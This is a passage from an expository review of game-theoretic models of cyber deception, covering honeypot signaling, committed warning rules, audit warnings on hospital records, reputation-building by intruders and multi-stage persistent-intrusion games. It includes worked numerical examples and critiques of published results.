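Suppose the attacker has the 90% detector, but the defender believes the attacker has the weaker one with β = 0.8 and α = 0.5. At 40% honeypots, the defender would disguise 36% of production machines and show 59% of honeypots honestly. The attacker's best reply would be to treat every alarm as proof of a lie, and so attack 77% of the production machines and 22% of the honeypots. This modest error would lower the defender's payoff from −3.85 to −4.06, wiping out the gain from being detectable and leaving the defender slightly worse off than if the attacker had no detector.

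A defender who doesn't know that a detector exists loses far more. If they stop at 42% honeypots and make every machine look like a production machine, they would expect a payoff of 0.58 but get about −3.7.

The attacker can also be wrong about his detector's error rates. He can measure them only on machines whose type he already knows, and another company's honeypots may behave differently. If he acts as though he had the 90% detector but has the weaker one, a defender who knows this does best by showing every machine honestly. If 40% of the machines are honeypots, false alarms would lead the attacker to leave 42% of the production machines alone. His payoff would be 1.58, compared with 2.15 if he knew the true rates, and the defender's would be −2.42 instead of −2.69.

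Zhang and colleagues describe a variant in which only the receiver knows how accurate the evidence is. The sender's type is a number, and lying lowers the sender's utility, as in Kartik's model. When a range of types all make the same report, the receiver investigates which part of the range the true type lies in. But in their definition of equilibrium, the sender still chooses its best strategy given the distribution of the evidence, and they don't specify what it believes about the rates it can't observe. A full treatment would give the attacker (the receiver) a second hidden type, his skill at detection, and give the defender (the sender) a prior over it.

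### Testing the machine or the disguise

The model also assumes that the detector responds to lies, but the timing test described by Pawlick and Zhu responds to the machine itself. Suppose the test gives a slow result for 90% of honeypots and 30% of production machines, whatever they look like. When a machine looks like a production machine, a slow result is suspicious, and the rates match those of the detector in the main example. When it looks like a honeypot, a fast result is suspicious, and this occurs for 70% of disguised production machines and 10% of honest honeypots. The model requires the same pair of rates for both appearances, which such a test provides only if its two error rates, here 10% and 30%, are equal.

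If the disguise can't affect the test result, the attacker can ignore appearances and rely on the test. Pooling equilibria then exist for every share of honeypots, including the middle range, and the test gives the defender no reason to tell the truth. The defender can still gain from the attacker's mistakes. At 40% honeypots, the attacker would attack 70% of production machines and 10% of honeypots, giving the defender a payoff of −3.82, compared with −4 without the test.

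The results about mixed and truthful appearances therefore apply to detectors that pick up traces of the disguise. The examples in Pawlick and colleagues' case study include incoming traffic that all comes from one automated source and simulated mouse movements that don't resemble a person's. To know which results apply, a defender would need to find out whether attackers are examining the hardware or the fake activity on it.

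## What does a defender gain by committing to a signaling rule in advance?

In the games so far, the defender knows what each machine is before choosing how to present it, so the attacker discounts the appearance. A defender who publishes a signaling rule beforehand and then has to follow it can often do better.

In the two-stage security game of Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, the rule determines when the defender warns an attacker who approaches a randomly protected target and when the defender stays silent. The attacker knows how often the target is protected, but not whether it is protected at that moment.

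### A warning that is sometimes false

Suppose a target is protected on 30% of visits. The attacker gains 4 if he attacks when it is unprotected, loses 5 if he attacks when it is protected, and gets 0 if he withdraws. Without signals, his expected gain from attacking is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3, so he attacks on every visit and succeeds on 70% of them.

Now suppose the defender always warns him when the target is protected, and also warns him about 54% of the time when it is not:

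| Signal | Protected (share of visits) | Unprotected (share of visits) | Chance of protection | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30% | 37.5% | 44.4% | Withdraws |
| Silence | 0% | 32.5% | 0% | Attacks |

After a warning, attacking has an average payoff of zero for the attacker, and Xu and colleagues assume that he then withdraws. Successful attacks fall from 70% to 32.5% of visits without any extra protection. His average payoff is still 0.325 × 4 = 1.3, because the attacks he gives up had an average payoff of zero. Xu and colleagues prove that a rule that is optimal for the defender never changes the attacker's payoff.

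The rule fails if the defender gives even slightly too many false warnings. The false-warning rate is 15/28, or about 53.57%, and rounding it up to 54% would make attacking after a warning slightly profitable. The attacker would then ignore every warning and again succeed on 70% of visits. Warning at unprotected targets only 45% of the time would be safer. Successful attacks would rise to 38.5% of visits, but the warnings would still deter an attacker whose reward was 4.7 instead of 4.

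Attackers may also differ in how much they gain from a successful attack. If some would gain 6, the defender could deter them too by cutting false warnings to about 36%, but successful attacks would then make up 45% of visits. If fewer than a third of attackers are of this kind, fewer attacks succeed when the defender keeps the original rule and lets them ignore the warnings. Xu, Freeman and colleagues extend the model to such cases, including rules that give each type of attacker a different signal.

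### When warnings are worth sending

Over 100 visits, the rule prevents 37.5 successful attacks, but the defender gives up 30 captures because attackers now withdraw from every protected target. If the defender loses 10 from each successful attack and gains 2 from each capture, its average payoff per visit rises from −6.4 to −3.25.

With this attacker, warnings help only if the defender's gain from a capture is less than 1.25 times the defender's loss from a successful attack. This threshold is the attacker's penalty divided by his reward, 5/4. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's ratio of gain to loss equals the attacker's ratio of penalty to reward, so signaling never helps.

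A defender who values captures more highly may want to encourage attacks. If the target were protected on 60% of visits, the attacker would stay away. The defender could instead send a "safe to attack" signal on every unprotected visit and on just over half of the protected ones. The attacker would then attack on 72% of visits and be caught on 32%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this case fits a honeypot, where the defender has little to lose and wants to catch the intruder.

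In the air-marshal example, 9 marshals cover 20 identical flights. An attacker gains 1 from attacking an unprotected flight and loses 1 on a protected one, so he expects to gain 0.1. That is enough to make him attack, and he succeeds 55% of the time. If the captain sometimes announces a marshal who isn't there, the chance of a successful attack falls to 10%. Signaling helps this much because the attacker was already close to withdrawing.

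### The connection to Bayesian persuasion

The warning rule is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses in advance how a signal will depend on the truth. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

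The attacker withdraws when he believes the chance of protection is at least 4/9, so a defender who protects 30% of visits can warn on up to 0.3 / (4/9) = 67.5% of them and still make him withdraw at each warning. To find the sender's best payoff, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. In the warning example, the relevant part of this curve is a straight line from −10, when the attacker is sure there is no protection, to 0, when he puts the chance at 4/9. At a belief of 30%, the line gives the defender a payoff of −3.25, compared with −6.4 without signals.

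They also show that no other form of communication with the same payoffs can give the sender more, so −3.25 is an upper limit on what a defender could achieve with warnings, whether or not commitment is realistic.

Commitment would also prevent the sudden drop in Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game, where the defender's payoff fell to −390 once the attacker faced 59 production machines and only 40 honeypots. Suppose the defender had committed to describing all 40 honeypots and 58 of the production machines as honeypots, and the last production machine as a production machine. By attacking the 98 apparent honeypots, the attacker would gain 58 × 15 = 870 and lose 40 × 22 = 880. He would therefore attack only the last machine, and the defender would get 58 − 10 = 48.

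### What happens without commitment

If the attacker believed the warnings, a defender with an unprotected target would want to warn him every time to avoid the loss of 10 that follows silence. But if every visit produced a warning, the chance that a target was protected would still be 30% after a warning. The attacker would ignore it, and 70% of visits would again end in a successful attack. A defender with a protected target would also be tempted to break the rule, since silence would lead to a capture worth 2.

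Xu and colleagues argue that the defender will follow the rule because attackers would otherwise stop trusting it. That argument relies on future visits, which the model leaves out, and on attackers being able to notice when the defender breaks the rule. Because the rule allows false warnings, a single one doesn't show that the defender has broken it, and attackers would have to compare many visits to tell.

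Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study receivers who can see how often a sender uses each message but not how the sender chooses it. A rule is credible in their sense if the sender can't gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies the same. The warning rule fails this test:

| Per 100 visits | Published rule | Undetected change |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 67.5 | 67.5 |
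| Attacks on protected targets | 0 | 30 |
| Attacks on unprotected targets | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| Defender's average payoff | −3.25 | +0.35 |

In the second column, the defender stays silent at every protected target and gives the warnings to unprotected ones. These payoffs hold if attackers still trust the rule. The defender gains from the same sort of swap under any rule that influences the attacker, because the defender prefers attacks on protected targets and the attacker prefers unprotected ones. Lin and Liu prove that such opposed preferences prevent any useful communication when receivers can check only how often each signal is sent.

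### Can attackers learn that a rule is genuine?

A network defender could have software issue the warnings, so that nobody decides case by case. This removes the temptation to make an exception during a visit, but the defender can still rewrite the software, and the attacker sees only its output.

Attackers who share their experiences could detect the swap in the table. Under the published rule, nobody who attacks after silence is ever caught, so a few captures would expose the change. It would be harder to notice if the defender cut protection from 30% to 20% of visits and kept issuing the same number of warnings. Attacks after silence would still always succeed. The chance of protection after a warning would fall from 44% to 30%, but only attackers who ignored warnings could find out. They would need about 50 such attacks to tell the two rates apart, and 15 to 22 of those attacks would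 end in capture.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of credible commitment often involve outside enforcement, such as laws that require prosecutors to disclose evidence and registries that record the design of a drug trial before it starts. For a network, an independent auditor could inspect both the warning software and the protection behind it.

A defender who can prove claims about the defenses can sometimes do as well without committing to a rule. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) considers senders who can withhold information but can't lie, and who care only about what the receiver does. If the possible facts are varied enough and the receiver has two options, such a sender can do as well as one who commits. For example, an auditor might certify that 12 of a company's 40 servers have extra monitoring, and that all 12 are on a published list of 27. A listed server then has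 a 12/27, or 44.4%, chance of being monitored, so our attacker would leave the listed servers alone and attack the other 13, which are 32.5% of the total, the same share as under the random rule. This would work only if the defender cared solely about preventing attacks and the attacker couldn't find out which servers had the extra monitoring. *Security Games with Information Leakage*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, treats such partial observation of the actual defenses as a significant practical concern.

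### Warnings on hospital records

Hospital staff need quick access to patient records, so security teams usually check suspicious access afterward. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models a system that can first warn the user that the access may be investigated. The user then proceeds or quits, and the hospital audits a limited number of cases at the end of the day.

Yan and colleagues model hospital employees who open the record of a patient with the same last name. An attacker gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if someone does. The hospital loses 400 from a missed attack and gains 100 from catching one. If it can audit 10% of these cases and issues no warnings, the attacker proceeds and the hospital's expected payoff is −350. Under the best rule, leaving aside the inconvenience to honest staff, the hospital warns 60% of users and audits one in six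 of them, which is just enough to make a warned attacker quit. It never audits the other 40%. This raises its expected payoff to −160.

This rule also gives the hospital a reason to break it at the end of the day. Attackers quit when they see a warning, so audits of users who proceeded after one find only honest staff. Any completed attack is among the cases without a warning, so the hospital would rather audit those. If attackers expected it to do so, the warnings would no longer deter them.

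Yan and colleagues tested their method on 10.75 million accesses over 56 working days at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The records supplied the number and timing of alerts, while a domain expert helped set the payoffs and the model supplied a perfectly rational attacker. Compared with the best policy without warnings, the method reduced the hospital's expected loss as follows:

| Audits per day | Low cost when honest staff quit | High cost when honest staff quit |
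|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

In the last column, the defender also sets aside 5% of the audit budget for repeated attempts, instead of 1%. These attempts matter because an attacker who sees a warning might quit and try again until he sees none. In the air-marshal version of the game, too, the absence of a warning means that the target is unprotected. If the attacker in the first example could move freely between machines on a network, he would need about three tries on average to find an unprotected one, and would then gain 4 instead of 1.3.

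Yan and colleagues reply that quitting essentially reveals who the attacker is, so the hospital can watch for a second attempt. But in the hospital's logs, 18.6% of users quit after a warning, and most were presumably honest. A second attempt is stronger evidence of an attack than quitting, although honest staff may also return to a record they need. Experiments with human players, covered later, test whether people respond to warnings as these models assume.

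### Signals about a moving target

Moving-target defense repeatedly changes a system so that an attacker's information goes out of date. *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, combines it with a signaling rule that the defender commits to in advance. In its model, the defender keeps a valuable resource on one of several machines and may move it once. The attacker can attack one machine. Attacking lowers his payoff, but if the resource is there, he gains 1 and the defender loses 1.

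The example has three machines, and an attack costs 1/3. The defender's cost of moving is 1.5 times the square of the probability of a move. Without signals, the defender does best to make all three locations equally likely. The attacker then expects no net gain from attacking and withdraws, while moving costs the defender 0.667.

With signals, the defender leaves the resource where it is half the time. Half of those times, the defender says so and the attacker takes the resource. In all other cases, the defender names one of the other two machines, using a rule that makes all three locations equally likely given the signal, and the attacker withdraws. Successful attacks rise from zero to 25%, but moving costs only 0.375, so the total cost falls to 0.625.

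Signals help more when moving has a higher cost. With four machines and a cost factor of 6 instead of 1.5, Feng and colleagues report savings of up to 0.3, based on a graph, but their formulas give at most about 0.22.

The benefit depends on assuming that the cost of moving grows with the square of the probability of a move. Feng and colleagues prove that signals never help if the cost is proportional to the probability itself. A proportional cost seems more natural for a single resource, because a move should cost the same however likely it was beforehand. A squared cost would make more sense for a defender who moved a share of many resources at once and overloaded the network by moving too many.

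### Measuring the value of deception

Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, propose two measures for comparing defenses. Both start from the same pair of games. In one, the defender commits to a random allocation of protection. The other also allows decoys, whose cost counts against the defender. If U₀ and U₁ are the defender's equilibrium payoffs without and with decoys, then:

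- value of deception = U₁ / U₀
- price of transparency = U₁ − U₀

If decoys raise the defender's payoff from 10 to 13, the value of deception is the ratio, 1.3, and the price of transparency is the difference, 3. Shahin and colleagues recommend the ratio for comparing settings and the difference for budgeting. They restrict the ratio to cases where the baseline payoff U₀ is positive, which excludes most of the examples here. The warning rule raised the payoff from −6.4 to −3.25, but the ratio would be 0.51, and a ratio below 1 would normally indicate a loss.

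Even when payoffs are positive, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to all the defender's payoffs in the warning example changes nobody's behavior and gives a ratio of 1.88, while adding 100 gives 1.03. The difference stays at 3.15, so it is the safer measure.

Their theorems about when decoys are worthwhile are mostly simple comparisons of costs and benefits. Decoys add nothing if attackers never fall for them, or if each one costs more than its maximum benefit. One theorem gives an upper limit on the value of deception, but the limit as printed is the larger of 1 and that value itself, which any number would satisfy.

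By another theorem, if each extra decoy adds no more to the defender's payoff than the one before, the defender should keep adding decoys until the next one would cost more than it adds. Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game doesn't meet that condition. With 100 production machines, each of the first 68 honeypots adds 5 to the defender's payoff, and the 69th adds 760 because it deters the attacker. If honeypots cost 6 each, a defender who followed the stopping rule would install none and get −1,000, while installing 69 would give −314. If the defender committed in advance to a rule for describing its machines, each honeypot would add about 16 until the attacker had no reason to attack any machine. The condition would then hold, and the stopping rule would lead the defender to install enough honeypots.

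## What does a second round of play reveal about the attacker?

An attacker who will face the defender again may behave well at first so that the defender trusts him later, when there is more to take.

Suppose a user works on a company's network for two rounds. In round one, an intruder can either behave normally or steal files worth 2 to him, which exposes him and ends his access. Legitimate users always behave normally. In round two, the defender permits or restricts access to a more valuable system. If an intruder gets in, he gains 10 and the defender loses 4. The defender loses 1 by restricting a legitimate user. All other round-two payoffs are zero. For now, we ignore the defender's loss from the first-round theft.

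If there were no second round, every intruder would take the files, because a payoff of 2 is better than nothing, and anyone who behaved well must be legitimate. With a second round, good behavior no longer proves that someone is legitimate.

### When an intruder waits

Let μ be the probability that a user who behaved well in round one is an intruder. On average, the defender loses 4μ by permitting access and 1 − μ by restricting it. The defender therefore permits access if 4μ < 1 − μ, or μ < 0.2.

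If fewer than 20% of users are intruders, all the intruders wait. The defender then learns nothing about who is an intruder and lets everyone in, so each intruder gains 10 instead of 2. With 10% intruders, the defender loses 0.4 per user, which is less than the 0.9 it would lose by refusing everyone.

This is the only equilibrium when intruders are that rare. If some intruders grabbed the files, the users who behaved well would be even less likely to be intruders, so the defender would still admit those users. The intruders who had grabbed the files for a payoff of 2 would then have done better by waiting. The result doesn't depend on an off-path belief, because only intruders ever grab files.

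Now suppose that 40% of users are intruders. If they all waited, the defender would refuse everyone, and they would have done better to take the files. If they all took the files, the defender would admit everyone else, and waiting would have been better. So they randomize, and the intruders who wait must make up exactly 20% of the users who behave well. If a fraction w of intruders waits, then

0.4w / (0.4w + 0.6) = 0.2

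which gives w = 0.375. An intruder therefore grabs the files 62.5% of the time. He is willing to randomize only if waiting is also worth 2, so the defender must admit 20% of the users who behaved well.

| Share of intruders | Intruders who grab | Chance that a well-behaved user is an intruder | Well-behaved users admitted | Intruder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 40% | 62.5% | 20% | 20% | 2 |
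| 80% | 93.75% | 20% | 20% | 2 |

The second round helps intruders only when they are rare. When they are common, their average payoff is 2, the same as without a second round, and legitimate users are harmed. If 40 of 100 users are intruders, the defender admits 12 legitimate users and 3 intruders in round two and refuses the other 48 legitimate users. The defender's loss in that round is 60.

Commitment would help the defender here too. Suppose the defender could promise in advance to admit slightly fewer than 20% of the users who behave well. Every intruder would then grab the files, and the second-round loss would fall from 60 to about 48. Intruders would make 15 more grabs, so the promise is worthwhile if the defender loses less than 0.8 from each. But once the intruders had revealed themselves, the defender would want to break the promise and admit everyone who was left.

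A defender can also make waiting less attractive by resetting passwords between the rounds. If the resets have more than an 80% chance of shutting an intruder out, waiting is worth less than 2 to him even if the defender admits everyone, so he grabs the files at once. When intruders are rare, this is better for the defender if the loss from the grab is less than the 4 lost in a later break-in, ignoring the inconvenience of the resets.

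Repetition alone doesn't produce this kind of restraint. In the honeypot simulations by Xu and colleagues, the players met thousands of times, but neither gave up a gain to influence what the other would believe later.

### Patient and impatient intruders

Some intruders have little use for later access. A thief looking for card numbers might value the second system at only 1, so he would take the files worth 2 even if he were certain of getting in later. He is the impatient type, and an intruder who values the second system at 10 is the patient type.

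Round one always exposes the impatient type. What happens to the patient type depends on how many of them there are. The following table assumes 60 legitimate users and 40 intruders:

| Patient intruders | Impatient intruders | Exposed in round one | Still hidden | Admitted in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 12 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 12 |

In the second row, 5 of the patient intruders grab the files along with the 20 impatient ones, leaving 15 still hidden. In the last row, none of the patient intruders needs to grab the files. Once the impatient ones have gone, the 12 patient ones make up only 17% of the remaining 72 users, so the defender admits everyone.

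In the last row, round one exposes more intruders than in the other rows, but four times as many reach the valuable system. The defender still does better, losing 48 in round two instead of 60, because it refuses no legitimate users.

Intruders caught early are a misleading sample. In the last row, all 28 of them are impatient. A security team that studied only those cases would conclude that intruders strike as soon as they can. If the team then treated good behavior as proof of honesty in a network like the one in the second row, all 20 patient intruders would wait and get in, and the defender would lose 80 instead of 60.

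### Building a reputation and spending it

The two-round game is a small version of a model from the economics of competition. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) study a monopolist that faces a series of possible rivals. Fighting a rival that enters the market is costly, but it might deter the next one.

If everyone knows that fighting is unprofitable, this threat fails. The monopolist would not fight the last rival, since no one would be left to deter, so that rival would enter regardless of earlier fights. The monopolist would then have no reason to fight the second-to-last rival either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox because it conflicts with the intuition that a chain would fight early to protect its other markets.

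Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A monopolist that doesn't enjoy it can now gain by acting as if it did. In their example, rivals put the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting at 10%, and each would enter if the probability of a fight were below 50%. Every rival stays out until only three are left, however many there were at the start.

An intruder who behaves well is like the monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model that fights against its immediate interest to imitate one that enjoys fighting. The legitimate user is like the monopolist being imitated. With a 60% chance of a legitimate user and a threshold of 80%, their formula for how often the imitator fights gives 37.5%, the same as the share of intruders who wait.

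Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reach a similar conclusion in a companion article that models business in more detail. In their models, a firm may accept losses from an early price war because its reputation deters later entrants.

Unlike the monopolist, who wants to look dangerous and keep that reputation for as long as possible, the intruder wants to look harmless until he is ready to strike. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) comes closer to his situation. In its models, a person of uncertain motives becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work, and may at some point find it profitable to exploit that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) apply the idea to sources of secret intelligence and observe that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

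Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asks when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, given that using it may reveal it, and when to save it for a more important event. An intruder with a stolen password faces the same choice. In the two-round game, he knows that the later prize is worth 10. If it were equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, waiting would be worth 5 to an intruder who was sure of being admitted, and he would still wait. If the chance of a prize were only 10%, he would take the files immediately.

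### Normal-looking attacks and honeypots

In the models so far, the defender could only permit or restrict access. In *Deceptive Attack and Defense Game in Honeypot-Enabled Networks* (La, Quek and colleagues, 2016), both sides can deceive. The game is set in the "internet of things", where everyday devices such as meters and appliances are connected to a network. Attackers may be active or passive, and an attack can look suspicious or normal. The defender can respond with a honeypot to trap the attacker.

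La and colleagues find equilibria for a one-shot game and a repeated one. In the repeated game, the players update their beliefs using Bayes' rule as the game goes on (Diamantoulakis, Dalamagkas and colleagues, *Game Theoretic Honeypot Deployment in Smart Grid*, 2020).

The main result is a threshold in the frequency of active attackers. Above it, both sides rely on deception. Attackers make their traffic look normal, and the defender deploys honeypots on a large scale. Below it, the defender can vary the response and still keep the attacker's success rate low.

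In the two-round game the order is reversed. The defender follows a fixed policy when intruders are rare and randomizes when they are common. One likely reason is that intruders in that game can avoid the defender's decision by taking the smaller prize and leaving. As intruders become more common, more of them do this, and the defender never has to refuse everyone. La and colleagues' result is closer to the game about motion sensors on phones, where malicious apps can't opt out and the defense may block every app once malicious ones are common.

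In *Strategic Deployment of Honeypots in Blockchain-based IoT Systems*, Commey, Hounsinou and Crosby (2024) build on the work of La and colleagues. They suggest that a sophisticated attacker, who looks like a normal user, might attack only 50% of the time to limit suspicion, while a naive attacker, who looks suspicious, attacks every time. But their game has no second round in which an attacker could benefit from being less suspected, so it doesn't explain the restraint they assume.

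They conclude that the defender should always deploy a honeypot if it costs less than the expected benefit at those attack rates. This can't be an equilibrium under their payoffs. Both types of attacker would lose by attacking a honeypot and get zero by staying away, so both would stay away, and the defender would pay for honeypots that catch nobody.

Their equilibrium with randomization has a related problem, because it requires one rate of honeypot deployment to make both types of attacker indifferent. A type that gains G from a real device and loses L to a honeypot is indifferent only when the rate is G / (G + L). If a sophisticated attacker had G = 60 and L = 40, and a naive one had G = 30 and L = 30, the rate would have to be 60% for the first and 50% for the second, so at any single rate at least one of them would not be indifferent.

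Diamantoulakis and colleagues also propose a repeated game for electricity networks, in which the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs and updates a belief about his type. They subtract a fixed amount from the attacker's payoff for each attack, partly because every attack may reveal something about who he is. In the two-round game, an exposed intruder loses the access he could otherwise have had later, which is worth 10 when 10% of users are intruders and 2 when 40% are. A fixed deduction would therefore understate how careful an intruder is when the defender trusts most users.

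### When the defender has something to hide

The defender's own signals can also carry over from one round to the next. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) study a defender who chooses in each period between short-term protection, such as police patrols, and capital defenses that remain partly effective in the next period. The defender then announces the choice truthfully, lies about it or keeps it secret. In their main examples, which last two periods, telling the truth costs nothing, secrecy costs 1 and a lie costs 2.

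In one example, the attacker doesn't know how effective the defender's patrols are. A successful attack gains him 20 and costs the defender 20. It succeeds a third of the time against a weak defender and a fifth of the time against a strong one, so an attack brings in 6.67 or 4 on average, before the attacker's costs. He initially puts the chance of a weak defender at 90%. Zhuang and colleagues report these outcomes:

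| Cost of an attack | Strong defender's first signal | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Truth | Attacks in both periods |
| 4 | Secrecy | Attacks everyone at first, then only weak defenders |
| 6 | Secrecy, which weak defenders copy a third of the time | Attacks 85% of secretive defenders at first, and all truthful ones |
| 8 | Truth | Never attacks |

At the lowest cost, the attacker learns little, and only from the results of his attacks. A failed attack lowers his estimate of the probability that the defender is weak from 90% to 88%, and a successful one raises it to about 94%.

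According to Zhuang and colleagues, a defender may prefer secrecy to disclosure when the cost of an attack is in the middle of the range. When an attack costs 4, the strong defender accepts a cost of 1 for secrecy in the first period to distinguish itself from weak defenders, which avoids an expected loss of 4 in the second. With these numbers, secrecy is not worthwhile for a defender who weighs a second-period loss at less than a quarter of the same loss today. Zhuang and colleagues report a similar result when the attacker is unsure how valuable the target is. In that case, the defender of a less valuable target uses secrecy to show that it isn't worth a second attack.

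However, a weak defender could also keep secrets by giving up the same amount. If secrecy convinced the attacker that a defender was strong, a weak defender would give up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 6.67 in the second period. It has more to gain from secrecy than a strong defender does, so the two types can't separate. Zhuang and colleagues miss this because their method recalculates the attacker's belief whenever a defender changes signals, as if the attacker could tell that a weak defender had just begun to keep secrets.

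The outcome at an attack cost of 6 allows imitation, but it isn't an equilibrium either. An attack rate of 85% makes a weak defender indifferent between secrecy and truth only if the defender ignores the second period. A weak defender who tells the truth will certainly be attacked again, while a secretive one might be left alone, so every weak defender would choose secrecy.

Their results on lying are sounder, because the lie keeps the attacker from telling the two types apart. In this example, both types are equally good at defense, but patrols cost one of them 4 and the other nothing. The high-cost defender invests in capital but claims to have paid for patrols. An attack brings in 6.67 on average against patrols and 10 against new capital defenses. Since 90% of defenders have patrols, an attacker who hears the claim expects 7, and he stays away if an attack costs him 8. The lie costs the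 high-cost defender 2, compared with 4 for real patrols and an expected loss of 10 for admitting the truth.

If the attacker sees at the start of the second period what the defender bought, the defender's lie works only once. If he never finds out, Zhuang and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the high-cost defender lies in both periods. By the second period, the defender has built up capital from both periods, so an attack would cost 9 and gain only 8, and the truth would deter an attacker who knew the defender's history. The defender needs the second lie only if the attacker would assume that a defender who admitted to having capital defenses had just installed them.

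Zhuang and colleagues found that equilibria with secrecy or deception were rare in their model compared with how often both occur in practice. They suspect the model assumes too much rationality and shared knowledge. They also searched mainly for equilibria without randomization. In the two-round game with 40% intruders, a search limited to such equilibria would find none.

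## Why do two stages fall short of a persistent intrusion, and what do longer models add?

An intruder who has taken over a clerk's account is usually still several steps away from what he wants. Security specialists call a long, stealthy attack on a chosen target an advanced persistent threat, or a persistent intrusion. In the account that Huang and Zhu give, it runs through these steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder studies the organization, its staff and its defenses.
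2. Initial entry: he gets into one computer, for example with a phishing email or an infected USB drive.
3. Foothold: he makes sure he can keep coming back.
4. Privilege escalation: he obtains rights that the account did not have.
5. Lateral movement: he goes from machine to machine toward the target.
6. Final attack: he copies confidential data or damages equipment.

A persistent intrusion can last for months. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) cites an industry report in which companies took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach and 69 days to contain it.

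The escalation game covers only the fourth step, with one request and one reply. It leaves out several things that matter over a longer attack:

- **The intruder's position.** A request for higher privileges is more dangerous from a manager's computer than from a trainee's.
- **Gains that depend on earlier steps.** Administrator rights may be worth little in themselves and a great deal as a route to something else.
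- **Evidence that accumulates.** A defender may see dozens of actions by the same user, none of them alarming alone.
- **Hidden types on both sides.** The defender doesn't know who is an intruder, and the intruder doesn't know how closely the defender is watching.
- **Unequal speeds.** An intruder may take several steps between one inspection and the next.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose 1% of users are intruders. To reach the target, an intruder has to take a series of steps, such as connecting to a neighboring server. Two-thirds of legitimate users also take any given step for their work. Each observed step therefore multiplies the odds that a user is an intruder by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after n steps they are 1.5ⁿ/99.

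| Steps seen | Chance that the user is an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 28.0% |
| 10 | 36.8% |
| 12 | 56.7% |

In a company with 10,000 users, all 100 intruders would take all twelve steps, but only about 76 of the 9,900 legitimate users would.

With the payoffs used earlier, the defender in the escalation game restricts a request when the estimated chance of an intruder is above 2/7, or 28.6%. The defender's estimate doesn't pass that level until the tenth step. After two steps it is about 2%, so an analyst who stopped there would conclude that the defender should permit everything.

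This calculation assumes that the steps are independent among legitimate users. If the same two-thirds of the staff took every step, perhaps because they all maintain servers, the first step would raise the probability of an intruder to 1.5% and the next eleven would leave it there. A defender who treated the steps as independent would wrongly put it at 57%.

An intruder can also reduce the evidence by skipping steps as often as legitimate users do, but this slows his progress. The patient intruder in the two-round game made a similar choice once, but in a long intrusion he has to make it at every step.

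### Huang and Zhu's multi-stage game

The game in Huang and Zhu's chapter runs from stage 0 to stage K. At each stage, the user and the defender act without seeing each other's current move, but both know everything that happened at earlier stages. The user's earlier actions serve as the messages. A single stage is not a signaling game, because the defender acts without first seeing the user's action at that stage.

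The history is the full list of past actions. The state, x, summarizes the history by recording what matters for the next move, such as which computer the user has reached or what privileges he holds. A fixed rule f gives the next state from the current state and the two actions.

Each player has a hidden type. The user is an intruder or a legitimate user, and the defender is sophisticated or primitive. A sophisticated defender has better monitoring, so an intruder who provokes a restriction loses more. Each player has a belief about the other's type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every stage, using the posterior from one stage as the prior for the next.

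To choose an action, a player adds the immediate payoff, J, to the value of the state to which the action leads:

Vₖ(x) = max E[ Jₖ + Vₖ₊₁(f(x, a₁, a₂)) ]

Nothing follows stage K, so a player can solve that stage first and work backward, a method called backward induction.

The effect on the escalation game can be large. Suppose administrator rights are still worth 4 to the intruder but also give him a 50% chance of reaching a target worth 100, and the defender loses whatever the intruder gains. A permit is then worth 54 to the intruder instead of 4, and the defender's threshold falls from 4/14 to 4/64, or about 6%. In the table above, the defender should now refuse at the fifth step instead of the tenth.

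Huang and Zhu add random noise to the payoffs so that players can't deduce each other's types from them, but noise only makes the payoffs less informative. A defender who had just suffered a loss of about 54 would have good reason to suspect an intruder, yet players in the model update their beliefs only from actions.

### The loop between beliefs and strategies

Backward induction requires beliefs at every stage, but those beliefs depend on the strategies it is supposed to find. Huang and Zhu propose starting with guessed beliefs, computing strategies from the last stage to the first, updating the beliefs from the first stage to the last, and repeating until nothing changes. They state that if this process doesn't converge, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium exists.

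That is wrong for a finite game. Kreps and Wilson proved, separately from their reputation model, that every finite game in which players remember what they have seen and done has a sequential equilibrium. Every sequential equilibrium is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so these games have a perfect Bayesian equilibrium too. The result applies to the chapter's case study, which has finitely many stages, actions and types, and whose players know the full history. The existence theorem stated in the chapter covers only games in which the players move once, at the same time.

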